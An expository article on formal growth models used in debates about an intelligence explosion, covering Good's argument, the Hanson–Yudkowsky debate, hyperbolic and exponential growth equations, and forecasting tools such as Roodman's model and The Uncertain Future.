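# Formal quantitative models in debates about an intelligence explosion

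## The dispute over an intelligence explosion and what a formal model adds

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI, so that each round of improvement speeds up the next. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether it can happen and how fast it would be. They have mostly argued in prose, by analogy with evolution, nuclear chain reactions or the industrial revolution. A formal quantitative model uses equations instead, so anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and see how much the forecast changes. Computer scientists wrote such models for AI as early as the 1980s, and the newest, from 2025 and 2026, are interactive simulations.

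The question has become less hypothetical because AI already does part of the work of building AI. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, AI has designed a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, writes code for new AI systems, and runs experiments to improve them. The paper also explains that the speed of AI progress matters because safety research and society's ability to respond may not speed up with it, and because a company a few months ahead of a rival could turn that lead into a wide gap in ability.

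### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

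Good's "unquestionably" claims more than his premises support. They imply that the machine could build a better one, but not how much better it would be, how long the job would take, or whether the next improvement would come as easily. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its successor scores 110. Good's premises hold in each of three cases. If every later gain is half the previous one, the scores run 115, 117.5 and so on, and never pass 120. If instead every machine beats its predecessor by 10% and every generation takes a year, ability grows at a steady 10% a year. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years.

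### The meanings of "singularity"

Much of the later debate used the term "technological singularity", which has caused confusion. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2010) found nine meanings in use, ranging from a shift to new forms of social organisation to the point when technological growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Most usage falls into three groups: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, and a limit to prediction.

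Accelerating change, the limit to prediction, and Good's intelligence explosion are different claims, and they support each other only when stated vaguely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), separated a modest and a strong version of each. The modest version of accelerating change, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong version is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which can be used to predict roughly when AI will arrive. The strong version of the limit to prediction, an idea from the writer Vernor Vinge, is that nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do without being at least as smart, so the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable. In the strong version of Good's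 idea, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until AI far exceeds human intelligence.

Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other strong claims. Vinge's claim rules out such forecasts, and Good's implies that the trend would not hold, because progress would speed up once machines did the research. Sandberg's review deals mainly with the meanings of "singularity" that involve growth, since those are the ones an equation can represent.

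The word "singularity" also causes confusion because in mathematics it means a point where a quantity in an equation becomes infinite. Infinite progress is one of Sandberg's nine meanings, and few people, if any, think it plausible. Yet critics have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they assume that everyone who uses the word means infinite progress.

Even people who agree on what "intelligence explosion" means tend to treat as one question whether progress would accelerate, when the acceleration would begin, and how far it would go.

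Progress can be fast without accelerating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the multiplier then stays at ten. The world would see a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous, but the curve of progress would have the same shape as before.

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and takeoff is the period between one stated level and a much higher one. A person can think takeoff would last only months and also think it is a century away.

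*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that an explosion could stall long before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, though discussions sometimes assume it would stop only there. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm, and training data may lack what a system needs to learn some skills.

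### Two unstated growth assumptions

The best-known argument about an intelligence explosion is between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, who had different views of how growth works. They exchanged long posts on a blog they then shared, with early rounds in June 2008 and the main debate late that year. The posts are collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their slang for a sudden, local jump in AI ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting such a jump to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He also expected it to leave one AI far smarter than anything else around.

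Hanson thought very fast growth was possible, but he doubted that a single project could far outpace everyone else. He had fitted the history of world output with a few eras of steady exponential growth, and Sandberg reports the doubling times as 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Farming therefore sped growth up about 250 times and industry about 140 times. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days, though the debate used a rounder figure of one month. In a later summary, *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson argued that only three events in the last few million years had raised overall growth rates suddenly and lastingly, namely the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. He added that gains had spread more equally with each, and that this seemed to be mainly because of better ways of sharing innovations.

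Yudkowsky replied to Hanson, "You are drawing the wrong graph." Hanson was plotting output against time. Yudkowsky wanted to plot it against the problem-solving power that went in, because in his account that power had stayed nearly constant for long stretches. Natural selection produced cats and beavers without itself changing much, and human brains produced science without being redesigned by it. Discoveries sped up because they led to other discoveries. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that rewrote its own design would change its problem-solving power, so Hanson's graph would not predict its progress. Drugs that each added five IQ points would leave that power mostly unchanged, and for those Yudkowsky was willing to believe in an economy that doubled about every seven years.

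Hanson replied in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* that this theory implies something doubtful about the past. If changes to the problem-solver matter most, the arrival of humans should have changed the growth rate far more than farming or industry did, yet the three changes look similar in size. Hanson also gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who invented the mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart led a team whose whole plan was to build tools that would help it build better tools. The team was years ahead of its time, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without having become radically productive even at making tools.

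Neither side had much data. Hanson's comparison rests on three events, and he called it a weak guide himself. To the possibility that each further step of self-improvement takes far more effort than the last, Yudkowsky answered that evolution had produced humans under roughly constant selection pressure without steps becoming exponentially slower. That is one case, and it concerns brains and genes rather than software research. The disagreement depended on how much extra improvement a given improvement leads to, and neither of them put a number on it in these exchanges. Yudkowsky later complained of "reference class tennis", in which each player returns to a favourite analogy. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, treated the dispute as a question about growth rates and proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns.

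### What a formal model consists of

A formal model has variables, which are the quantities that change; equations that say how they change; parameters, which are numbers the user can set; and an output, such as a date or a curve. The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute fits into a very small one. Let *A* be the level of technology, starting at 1, and let *P* be the problem-solving power at work on improving it. Suppose that

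rate of change of *A* = *k* × *P* × *A*

where *k* is a parameter. The factor *A* on the right is there because discoveries lead to other discoveries. Neither man wrote this equation, and it is a crude rendering of both.

If *P* stays fixed at 1 and *k* is 0.1 per year, technology grows exponentially, which means at a constant percentage rate, and doubles every 6.9 years. Raising *k* to 0.2 changes a parameter and shortens the doubling time to 3.5 years, but growth is still exponential. If the technology is itself the problem-solver, *P* equals *A* and the right-hand side becomes *k* × *A* × *A*. This changes the model structure, which is the choice of variables and equations rather than the numbers put into them. Growth is now hyperbolic, which means that the growth rate rises with the level of technology and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. With *k* back at 0.1, the first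 doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, and the equation reaches infinity in year 10.

| Year | *P* fixed, *k* = 0.1 | *P* fixed, *k* = 0.2 | *P* equal to *A*, *k* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 100 |

In these terms, Hanson expected *k* to jump roughly a hundredfold, as it had before, and Yudkowsky expected the equation to change. This disagreement is a crux, meaning that resolving it would change the conclusion of at least one of them. It is hard to resolve by observation because the faster exponential is ahead of the hyperbola for the first seven and a half years in the table.

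Sandberg compares the infinity in year 10 to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark where a theory no longer applies, so it is not a forecast. Something the equation leaves out will limit growth long before *A* becomes infinite. In this example, the height of that ceiling hardly affects the date, because growth reaches a ceiling of 10 in year 9 and a ceiling of 1,000 only a year later. A model can therefore give a fairly definite date for reaching the ceiling without predicting how high the ceiling is.

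The line between a parameter and the structure is not always sharp. If the equation is written as *k* times *A* raised to a power, the power is a parameter, but changing it can change the kind of growth. At 1 the growth is exponential. At 1.1, with *k* still 0.1, the curve reaches infinity after 100 years. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) said the most solid finding in the literature was that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. Several disputes about real AI research are about which side of such a threshold a measured number falls on.

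The choice of variable also affects whether progress looks linear or exponential. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so the same programs have improved roughly exponentially when measured in odds. There is no agreed scale of intelligence for AI in general, so many models instead track effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. For example, three times the computing power and algorithms twice as efficient give six times the effective compute. Effective compute is much easier to measure than intelligence, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even an unlimited amount might not make an AI good at tasks where nobody has a clear way to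 score the answers.

Since nobody knows the right value of *k*, modellers often use a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn from probability distributions and reports the distribution of results. If *k* is drawn uniformly from between 0.05 and 0.2 and the hyperbolic version is run 10,000 times, about 6,700 runs reach infinity within ten years. *P* is set equal to *A* in every run, so the 67% is the chance of an explosion within the decade only if that assumption holds. It accounts for uncertainty about *k* but not about the equation, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

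### Sandberg's case for models

Sandberg wrote that models "force us to show our assumptions". In his view, seeing how the outcome changes when the assumptions change may matter more than whether the forecasts can be trusted. By that standard, the table above is useful even though nobody should believe its numbers, because it shows that doubling *k* and replacing *P* are different kinds of change, which is easy to miss in prose.

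People's prior beliefs about explosive growth can bias their choice of model in either direction. Sandberg warned that people inclined to believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one, and an equation can make a hunch look like a result. Other people, including some economists, have chosen equations for the growth of knowledge precisely because those equations exclude explosive growth, on the ground that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thought this went too far, since an equation can fit the present and near future well and still fail later.

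Hanson advised building from concepts that a large research community has already tested, which for him meant the economics of growth. Sandberg's review includes many equations of that sort, for economies, populations and cities. But in 2010 he found a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion itself could occur, and he suggested that this might be the field's most important and hardest problem.

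## Growth equations that do and do not run away

The exponential and the hyperbola that stood in for Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views are both cases of a single equation:

rate of change of *X* = *g* × *X*^φ

Here *X* is the level of technology or knowledge, and *g* is a positive constant. The exponent φ sets how strongly the current level affects further growth. φ is 1 in Hanson's exponential and 2 in Yudkowsky's hyperbola. *X* reaches infinity in finite time only if φ is greater than 1.

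### The threshold at one

If *X* starts at 1 and φ is anything other than 1, the solution after *t* years is

*X*^(1 − φ) = 1 + (1 − φ) × *g* × *t*

If *g* is 0.1 per year and φ is 0.5, the solution is √*X* = 1 + 0.05*t*, so *X* grows forever but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. If φ is 1.5 instead, the solution is 1/√*X* = 1 − 0.05*t*. The right-hand side reaches zero in year 20, so *X* becomes infinite at that date. If φ is exactly 1, the solution is an exponential, which is finite at every date.

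| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 100 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

Doubling times show why the threshold is φ = 1. With φ at 1.5, the first doubling takes 5.9 years and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. With φ at 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. With φ at exactly 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years.

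Even when the exponent φ is above the threshold of 1, *X* can take centuries to reach infinity. Starting from *X* = 1, it takes 1/(*g* × (φ − 1)) years. With *g* = 0.1, that is 20 years for an exponent of 1.5 but a thousand years for 1.01.

The same reasoning works for any equation in which the rate of change of *X* is a positive function *f*(*X*). Growing by a small amount d*X* takes time d*X*/*f*(*X*), so the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/*f*(*X*) from the starting level to infinity. The equation runs away if that integral is finite. Otherwise, *X* stays finite at every date, however fast it grows.

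Several weaker effects can add up to an exponent above 1. In one model in Sandberg's review, population is fixed, and capital and existing technology both contribute to new technology. The model can reach infinity when the exponents on these two inputs sum to more than 1. Exponents of 0.6 and 0.5 are therefore enough, although neither would be enough alone.

Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose work Sandberg discusses, are among the economists who exclude explosive growth by assumption. They required that knowledge never become infinite in the future and never have been zero at a finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 violates the first requirement, and an exponent below 1 violates the second because the solution runs back to zero (20 years before the start when φ is 0.5). Only an exponent of exactly 1 meets both requirements, so their case for exponential growth rests on these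 assumptions rather than on measurement.

### Solomonoff's model of AI research

The earliest of these models to deal directly with AI came from Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered what would happen once machines could do computer science about as well as people. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let it equal 1 at the start, when it is all human. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the rate of spending on AI computers. The model has two assumptions:

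rate of change of *c* = *R* × *x*

rate of change of ln *x* = *A* × *c*

In the first equation, money buys artificial researchers, and it buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that computing power per dollar would double every four years with the human community alone, so *A* equals ln 2/4, or 0.1733.

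To combine the equations, rewrite the second as a rate of change of *x* equal to *A* × *c* × *x*, and divide it by the first. The *x* cancels, so each small increase in *c* raises *x* by *A* × *c*/*R* times as much. Adding up those increases from the starting point gives *R* × *x* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2. Since *R* × *x* is the rate of change of *c*,

rate of change of *c* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

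The square of *c* puts the equation above the threshold for any positive amount of spending. The waiting time is the integral of 1/[*A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*] from 1 to infinity:

| Spending rate *R* | Years to infinity, by direct integration | Years as Solomonoff printed them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.4 | 21.51 |

Solomonoff's figures, which Sandberg repeats, are about a tenth of a year too long. The slip does not affect the argument.

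A spending rate of 1 means that a year's budget, at starting prices, buys machines equal to the entire human research community. Cutting that budget a hundredfold multiplies the wait for an explosion by less than five. Human researchers are already making computing cheaper, so a project with little money mainly has to wait for prices to fall. At very low budgets, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, the time computing takes to become ten times cheaper if its price halves every four years. On these assumptions, cutting funding for AI research would be a weak way to delay an explosion.

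In one example with dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would cost $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to *R* = 0.1, and the equation reaches infinity in about 2036. Solomonoff thought the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within those 11 years, though he did not expect infinite growth. In the equation, hundredfold growth comes only six weeks before infinity. The equation also leaves out the wait for an earlier step, a general theory of problem solving, which Solomonoff thought could be anywhere from 1 to 50 years away.

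He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling. They had kept falling only because new technologies had replaced old ones, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past".

Solomonoff's model can be generalized by setting the rate of change of *x* to *A* × *c*^*p* × *x*^*q*, where his version has both exponents equal to 1. A value of *p* below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and a value of *q* below 1 means that improvements get harder to find as technology advances. The same steps show that *x* reaches infinity at a finite date only if *p* and *q* add up to more than 1. Lowering *p* alone to 0.5 just delays that date for *R* = 0.1 from 11 years to 18. If *q* also falls below 0.5, there is no such date. Solomonoff's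 conclusion therefore holds even with a good deal of duplicated work, but not if research also gets harder quickly enough. Researchers have since tried to measure this rise in difficulty with models of software research.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge

Vinge's essay on the singularity contains no equations. He argues that smarter-than-human minds would create still smarter ones "on a still-shorter time scale", which is consistent with growth that becomes infinite at a finite date and with growth that never does. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to put Vinge's argument into equations, and Sandberg summarises the discussion that followed between Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge.

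Moravec began by supposing that each unit of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a constant factor. If unaided people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computers speed up exponentially, as they had been doing. If computers produce the knowledge themselves, faster machines find ways to make machines faster and the equation runs away. Moravec then decided that this payoff from knowledge was far too optimistic, and tried weaker ones. Two of the resulting equations look almost the same:

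rate of change of *X* = *X* × (1 + log *X*)

rate of change of *X* = *X* × (1 + log² *X*)

Here log is the natural logarithm and log² is its square. If *L* is log *X*, then *L* grows at rate 1 + *L* in the first equation and 1 + *L*² in the second. With the plain logarithm, *X* is a double exponential, meaning that its growth rate itself grows exponentially, and it is finite at every date. With the squared logarithm, *L* is the tangent of *t*, which goes to infinity as *t* approaches about 1.57. Any exponent above 1 on the logarithm also makes *X* infinite at a finite date, so the φ threshold applies again, here to the logarithm.

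To put this in years, let *X* start at 1 and grow at an initial rate of 10% a year:

| Year | With log *X* | With log² *X* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 12.5 | 12 | 20 |
| 15 | 33 | 1.3 million |
| 15.7 | 45 | infinite |
| 30 | 194 million | – |

Kurzweil defended the plain logarithm. He found it hard to justify in theory a growth rate equal to the amount of knowledge raised to a power greater than 1. He compared knowledge to the internet, where doubling the users doubles the number of people served, but the value to each person rises only with the logarithm of the network's size. The total value of a network of *n* people is then *n* log *n*, rather than the *n*² given by Metcalfe's law. If *n* is instead the amount of knowledge, a growth rate proportional to *n* log *n* keeps it finite, while one proportional to *n*² makes it infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil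 also thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential.

The disagreement is about a single exponent, applied to a logarithm, that nobody had measured. The analogy with the internet is weak support for a value of exactly 1, since a network's usefulness to its users differs from the speed at which knowledge produces more knowledge. The exponent determines whether the curve becomes infinite, but this matters less for forecasting than it may seem. The finite curve is higher for the first ten years, and by year 50 its value has 65 digits, so any physical limit would stop both curves.

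In Kurzweil's own published model, knowledge also grows as a double exponential, partly because computing resources grow exponentially at a fixed rate set outside the model. Sandberg questioned why those resources would not also grow faster as knowledge increased. If they did, knowledge in Kurzweil's model would reach infinity in finite time, as in the others.

### Curves fitted to population and world output

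The other way to find the exponent is to estimate it from history. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a curve for world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. According to Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, they fitted the curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the fit had an error margin of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster did not expect the population to literally become infinite, according to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*

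The curve has the form *C*/(*T* − *t*), where *C* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. This corresponds to a φ of 2. Von Foerster argued that people can cooperate and copy each other's innovations, so a larger population may grow faster instead of running short of resources. The economist Michael Kremer later gave a more exact version, which Sandberg sets out. New technology raises output, and if income per person stays at subsistence level, extra output supports extra people. If technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population, then population also grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size, so its absolute increase is proportional to its square. Kremer tested this and found that larger populations had historically grown at higher percentage rates.

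On such a curve, population doubles whenever the time left halves. Population was about 3 billion in 1960, with 66 years to go, so it should have reached 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections were fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to falter around 1993. The growth rate had peaked earlier, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and later fell by half, but a change in the growth rate takes time to show in the total. Cohen thought the missing factor was that people might choose to have fewer children.

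Total economic output did not slow down as much as population, so later researchers fitted that. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. Hanson's doubling times for hunting, farming and industry come from the curve he preferred, which joins three exponentials and lets each transition be sharp or gradual. Hanson also tried two other curves on the same numbers:

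| Curve | Average error | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperbola | 10% | Infinite output in 2004 |
| Sum of four exponentials | 1.8% | A next era with a doubling time between about 3 weeks and 4 years |
| Three exponentials with adjustable transitions | 1.7% | A next era with a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The hyperbola fits poorly here, but it is also much simpler, with two or three parameters against eight for each of the others. The two combinations of exponentials fit almost equally well but give quite different forecasts, because they divide the last few centuries differently. The sum of four exponentials needs an extra era from 1730 to 1903, with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson found hard to interpret.

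Hanson then fitted both curves only to data from before 1900 and projected the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold. The sum of four exponentials gave 35-fold, while the preferred curve gave only 22-fold, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. The preferred curve fits the whole record slightly better, but its projection was less accurate in this test. One test cannot settle which curve is right, but it shows that a difference of 0.1 percentage points in average error is little reason to prefer one over the other.

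No one has observed the 6.3-year doubling time for industry. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and his curve places that rate in the middle of a slow transition to a faster one. After 2000, output took about 19 years to double, so the expected speed-up did not appear.

David Roodman, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the hyperbolic growth model in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He fitted world output since 10,000 BCE with an equation in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, but a shock such as a plague or a lucky invention can change the economy's whole later path. The best estimate of φ was 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by almost half.

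Roodman had hoped that the shocks would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. In twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, the shocks made the timing vary widely. One history exploded by 3000 BCE, and others had not exploded by 5000 CE. But starting from actual output in 2019, the fitted equation gave a median explosion date of 2047, give or take 16 years, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that no explosion would ever happen.

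Both that last number and the 67% from the random draws of *k* rest on the assumption that the equation has the right structure. Roodman tested this assumption in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language companion to the paper. He fitted the equation to the data up to each date and compared its forecast with the next observation. If the equation were right, the observations would fall evenly across the forecast range. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, because the industrial revolution was more sudden than the equation predicted. All four observations since 1990 were low, because recent growth has been slower than predicted.

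It will also be fairly easy to see whether the curve fails. The curve puts world output at about $500 trillion in 2037, in 1990 prices, compared with $74 trillion in 2019. To reach that level, output would have to grow by an average of about 11% a year, when it had been growing by less than 4%.

### What an infinite date means

The obvious objection to all these curves is that nothing real becomes infinite. The economist Robert Solow joked about the difference between a quantity that eventually passes any limit and one that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". His standard growth model avoids the problem by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate.

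Like Sandberg, Solomonoff replied that the infinity in his own model only marks where the equation stops applying. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, two physicists whom both Sandberg and Roodman quote, go further and interpret the date of such an infinity as the sign of an abrupt change of regime. Roodman also identifies an unrealistic assumption that creates the infinity. In the equations, innovation is a stream of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly, whereas real innovations take time to adopt.

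He illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, the economy adds its output to the stock of every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. The next generation adds 4 to each stock, raising each to 6 and output to 36, and the one after that raises output to 1,764. The growth rate rises every time because technology multiplies everything else, but output remains finite after any finite number of generations.

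Solow's fixed rate of technical progress is hardly more natural. Roodman found that once technology and the other inputs all respond to the size of the economy, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy either explodes or decays. The standard model produces constant growth because economists assume it. The historical record in rich countries does support that assumption, since growth per person there has been remarkably steady for the last two centuries.

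The reply refutes the claim that an infinity disproves an equation, but it does not establish how close to the infinite date the equation stays accurate, which a forecast needs. In Solomonoff's model, a hundredfold increase comes only six weeks before an infinite one, so a breakdown near the end would hardly matter. Von Foerster's population curve, however, failed 33 years before its infinite date, after a single doubling, and birth rates then fell gradually.

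Adding a factor that the equation omits can also change the outcome completely. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated economy took off about a thousand years sooner, but the take-off depleted the resources and output collapsed. Roodman concludes that the projections are best read as evidence that the world economy's path is unstable, in either direction.

Another physical objection is that growth needs energy and materials, which are limited. Nordhaus (2017) answers in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the amount needed per unit of output can fall very far. The energy used per calculation has dropped by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. The limits are therefore more distant than they look, but they still exist.

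### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, used a growth model to work out what signs of an approaching singularity should appear in economic statistics. The model combines labour, which grows slowly or not at all, with "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, labour remains a bottleneck, and better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth. If it is above 1, information capital accounts for a rising share of production and growth accelerates. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and computers improving by 10% a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

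In Nordhaus's simulated economy, computers improve at a fixed rate set outside the model, as in Kurzweil's model. Output eventually grows as a double exponential, which never reaches infinity at a finite date. In his post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson points out the oddity that growth accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. For practical purposes, Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year.

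He then compared six predictions with US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then a decline | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
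| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise, though the share of computers had recently fallen | Positive |
| Hidden gains from computing, showing up in other industries | No broad sign of them | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. Extending the recent trend in a straight line, Nordhaus found that the US would reach that point around 2100, give or take 20 years. He also found that information capital would need more than a century to dominate the capital stock, and concluded that the singularity "is not near".

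The falling rate of productivity growth is the strongest of these results, because productivity growth should rise in an economy approaching such a singularity. The projected dates are much weaker, because they come from extending straight lines, which is a poor way to predict a process that would mainly be one of acceleration. Nordhaus himself called projecting such trends "clearly a primitive exercise". The data also predate AI systems that do a substantial part of software research.

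More importantly, the tests cover only one route to fast growth, in which computers gradually replace labour throughout the economy. Later models divide this process into separate tasks. Nordhaus mentions the other route, in which knowledge speeds up its own production with an exponent above 1, but sets it aside because productivity growth had not accelerated and because he found it unattractive to assume that research has no diminishing returns. A feedback loop inside a few AI companies could grow substantially before it became visible in national accounts.

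### Choosing the curve and the data

Hanson's fits show that one set of numbers can support several forecasts, and other cases are more extreme. The physicist Theodore Modis collected a list of evolutionary turning points from various sources and fitted them with an S-shaped curve, on which change speeds up and then slows down. On this curve, the present falls about halfway through the history of the universe, and the acceleration is about to end. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major changes was doubling every decade. Sandberg also found a "mindstep equation", based on five data points, whose dates for fundamental shifts in human thinking converge on 2053.

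Lists of turning points are especially prone to bias. Besides warning that believers in a singularity tend to choose curves that contain one, Sandberg notes that recent events have more records and seem more dramatic, and that a researcher can pick convenient events without meaning to. Lists made this way tend to show events crowding together towards the present, whether or not change has accelerated.

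Population and output figures leave less room for this, but they have other weaknesses. There are no direct measurements of output for most of history, and Hanson's series relies on estimates that the economist Brad De Long derived from rough population figures. According to a comment on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, any curve fits the data if the researcher doesn't specify how the errors behave. Roodman's equation does specify this, so he could show that it had gone wrong in the nineteenth century and again after 1990. Few of the other historical fits allow such a check.

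Even a perfect fit to historical growth would be limited evidence about an intelligence explosion. Fitting a curve to history assumes that future growth will be part of a large process already under way. Good's argument is about a new cause, machines that design better machines, which had no effect on growth before such machines existed. Sandberg therefore thought that such data could probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion. Roodman's 1.55 describes how a human economy responded to its own size, and the exponent for AI research could be above or below 1 regardless of that figure.

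## Splitting a forecast into separate probability judgements

A forecaster can ask people what they believe about the separate things AI depends on, such as the price of computing, and then calculate what those beliefs imply together, rather than fitting a curve to history. In December 2009 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced The Uncertain Future, a web application that did this. Its main developers were Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon, Thomas McCabe, Michael Anissimov and Rolf Nelson.

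Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, complained that the best-known futurists each concentrated on one story about the future. Kurzweil, for example, gave ranges of dates for AI's development but no probabilities. Psychologists had found that even experts become too confident in specific scenarios that are easy to picture, and Rayhawk and colleagues hoped that asking separate questions would counteract this overconfidence.

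### The Uncertain Future

Users first entered the probability that human-level AI is possible at all. They then estimated when Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would end, how much computation a working model of the brain would need, how much money the best-funded project would have, and when neuroscientists would know enough to build the model. Further questions covered AI not based on the brain, nuclear war and other disasters, and ways of making researchers more intelligent, such as embryo selection. For most questions, users gave a best guess and a degree of uncertainty, which the program turned into a probability distribution. A user who knew nothing about nuclear risk could adopt the experts' estimates shown beside the entry box.

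The program combined the entries in a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which ones directly affect which. Each variable has a rule that gives the probabilities of its possible values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the continuous-time version, a variable can change at any moment, so a project might lack the hardware in 2030 and have it by 2040. Users could change the parameters but not the arrows or the rules, which the developers had fixed.

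Most of the arithmetic is simple. According to *A5 Math*, one of the tool's technical pages, the probability of brain-like AI by a given year is the product of three probabilities: that AI is possible, that the best-funded project can afford enough hardware, and that neuroscience knows enough. Suppose a user's entries imply 90%, 60% and 50% for 2040, along with a 20% chance of some other kind of AI and a 10% chance of a disaster:

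| Event by 2040 | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain-like AI | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 27% |
| AI of either kind | 0.27 + 0.2 − 0.27 × 0.2 | 42% |
| AI or a disaster | 0.416 + 0.1 − 0.416 × 0.1 | 47% |

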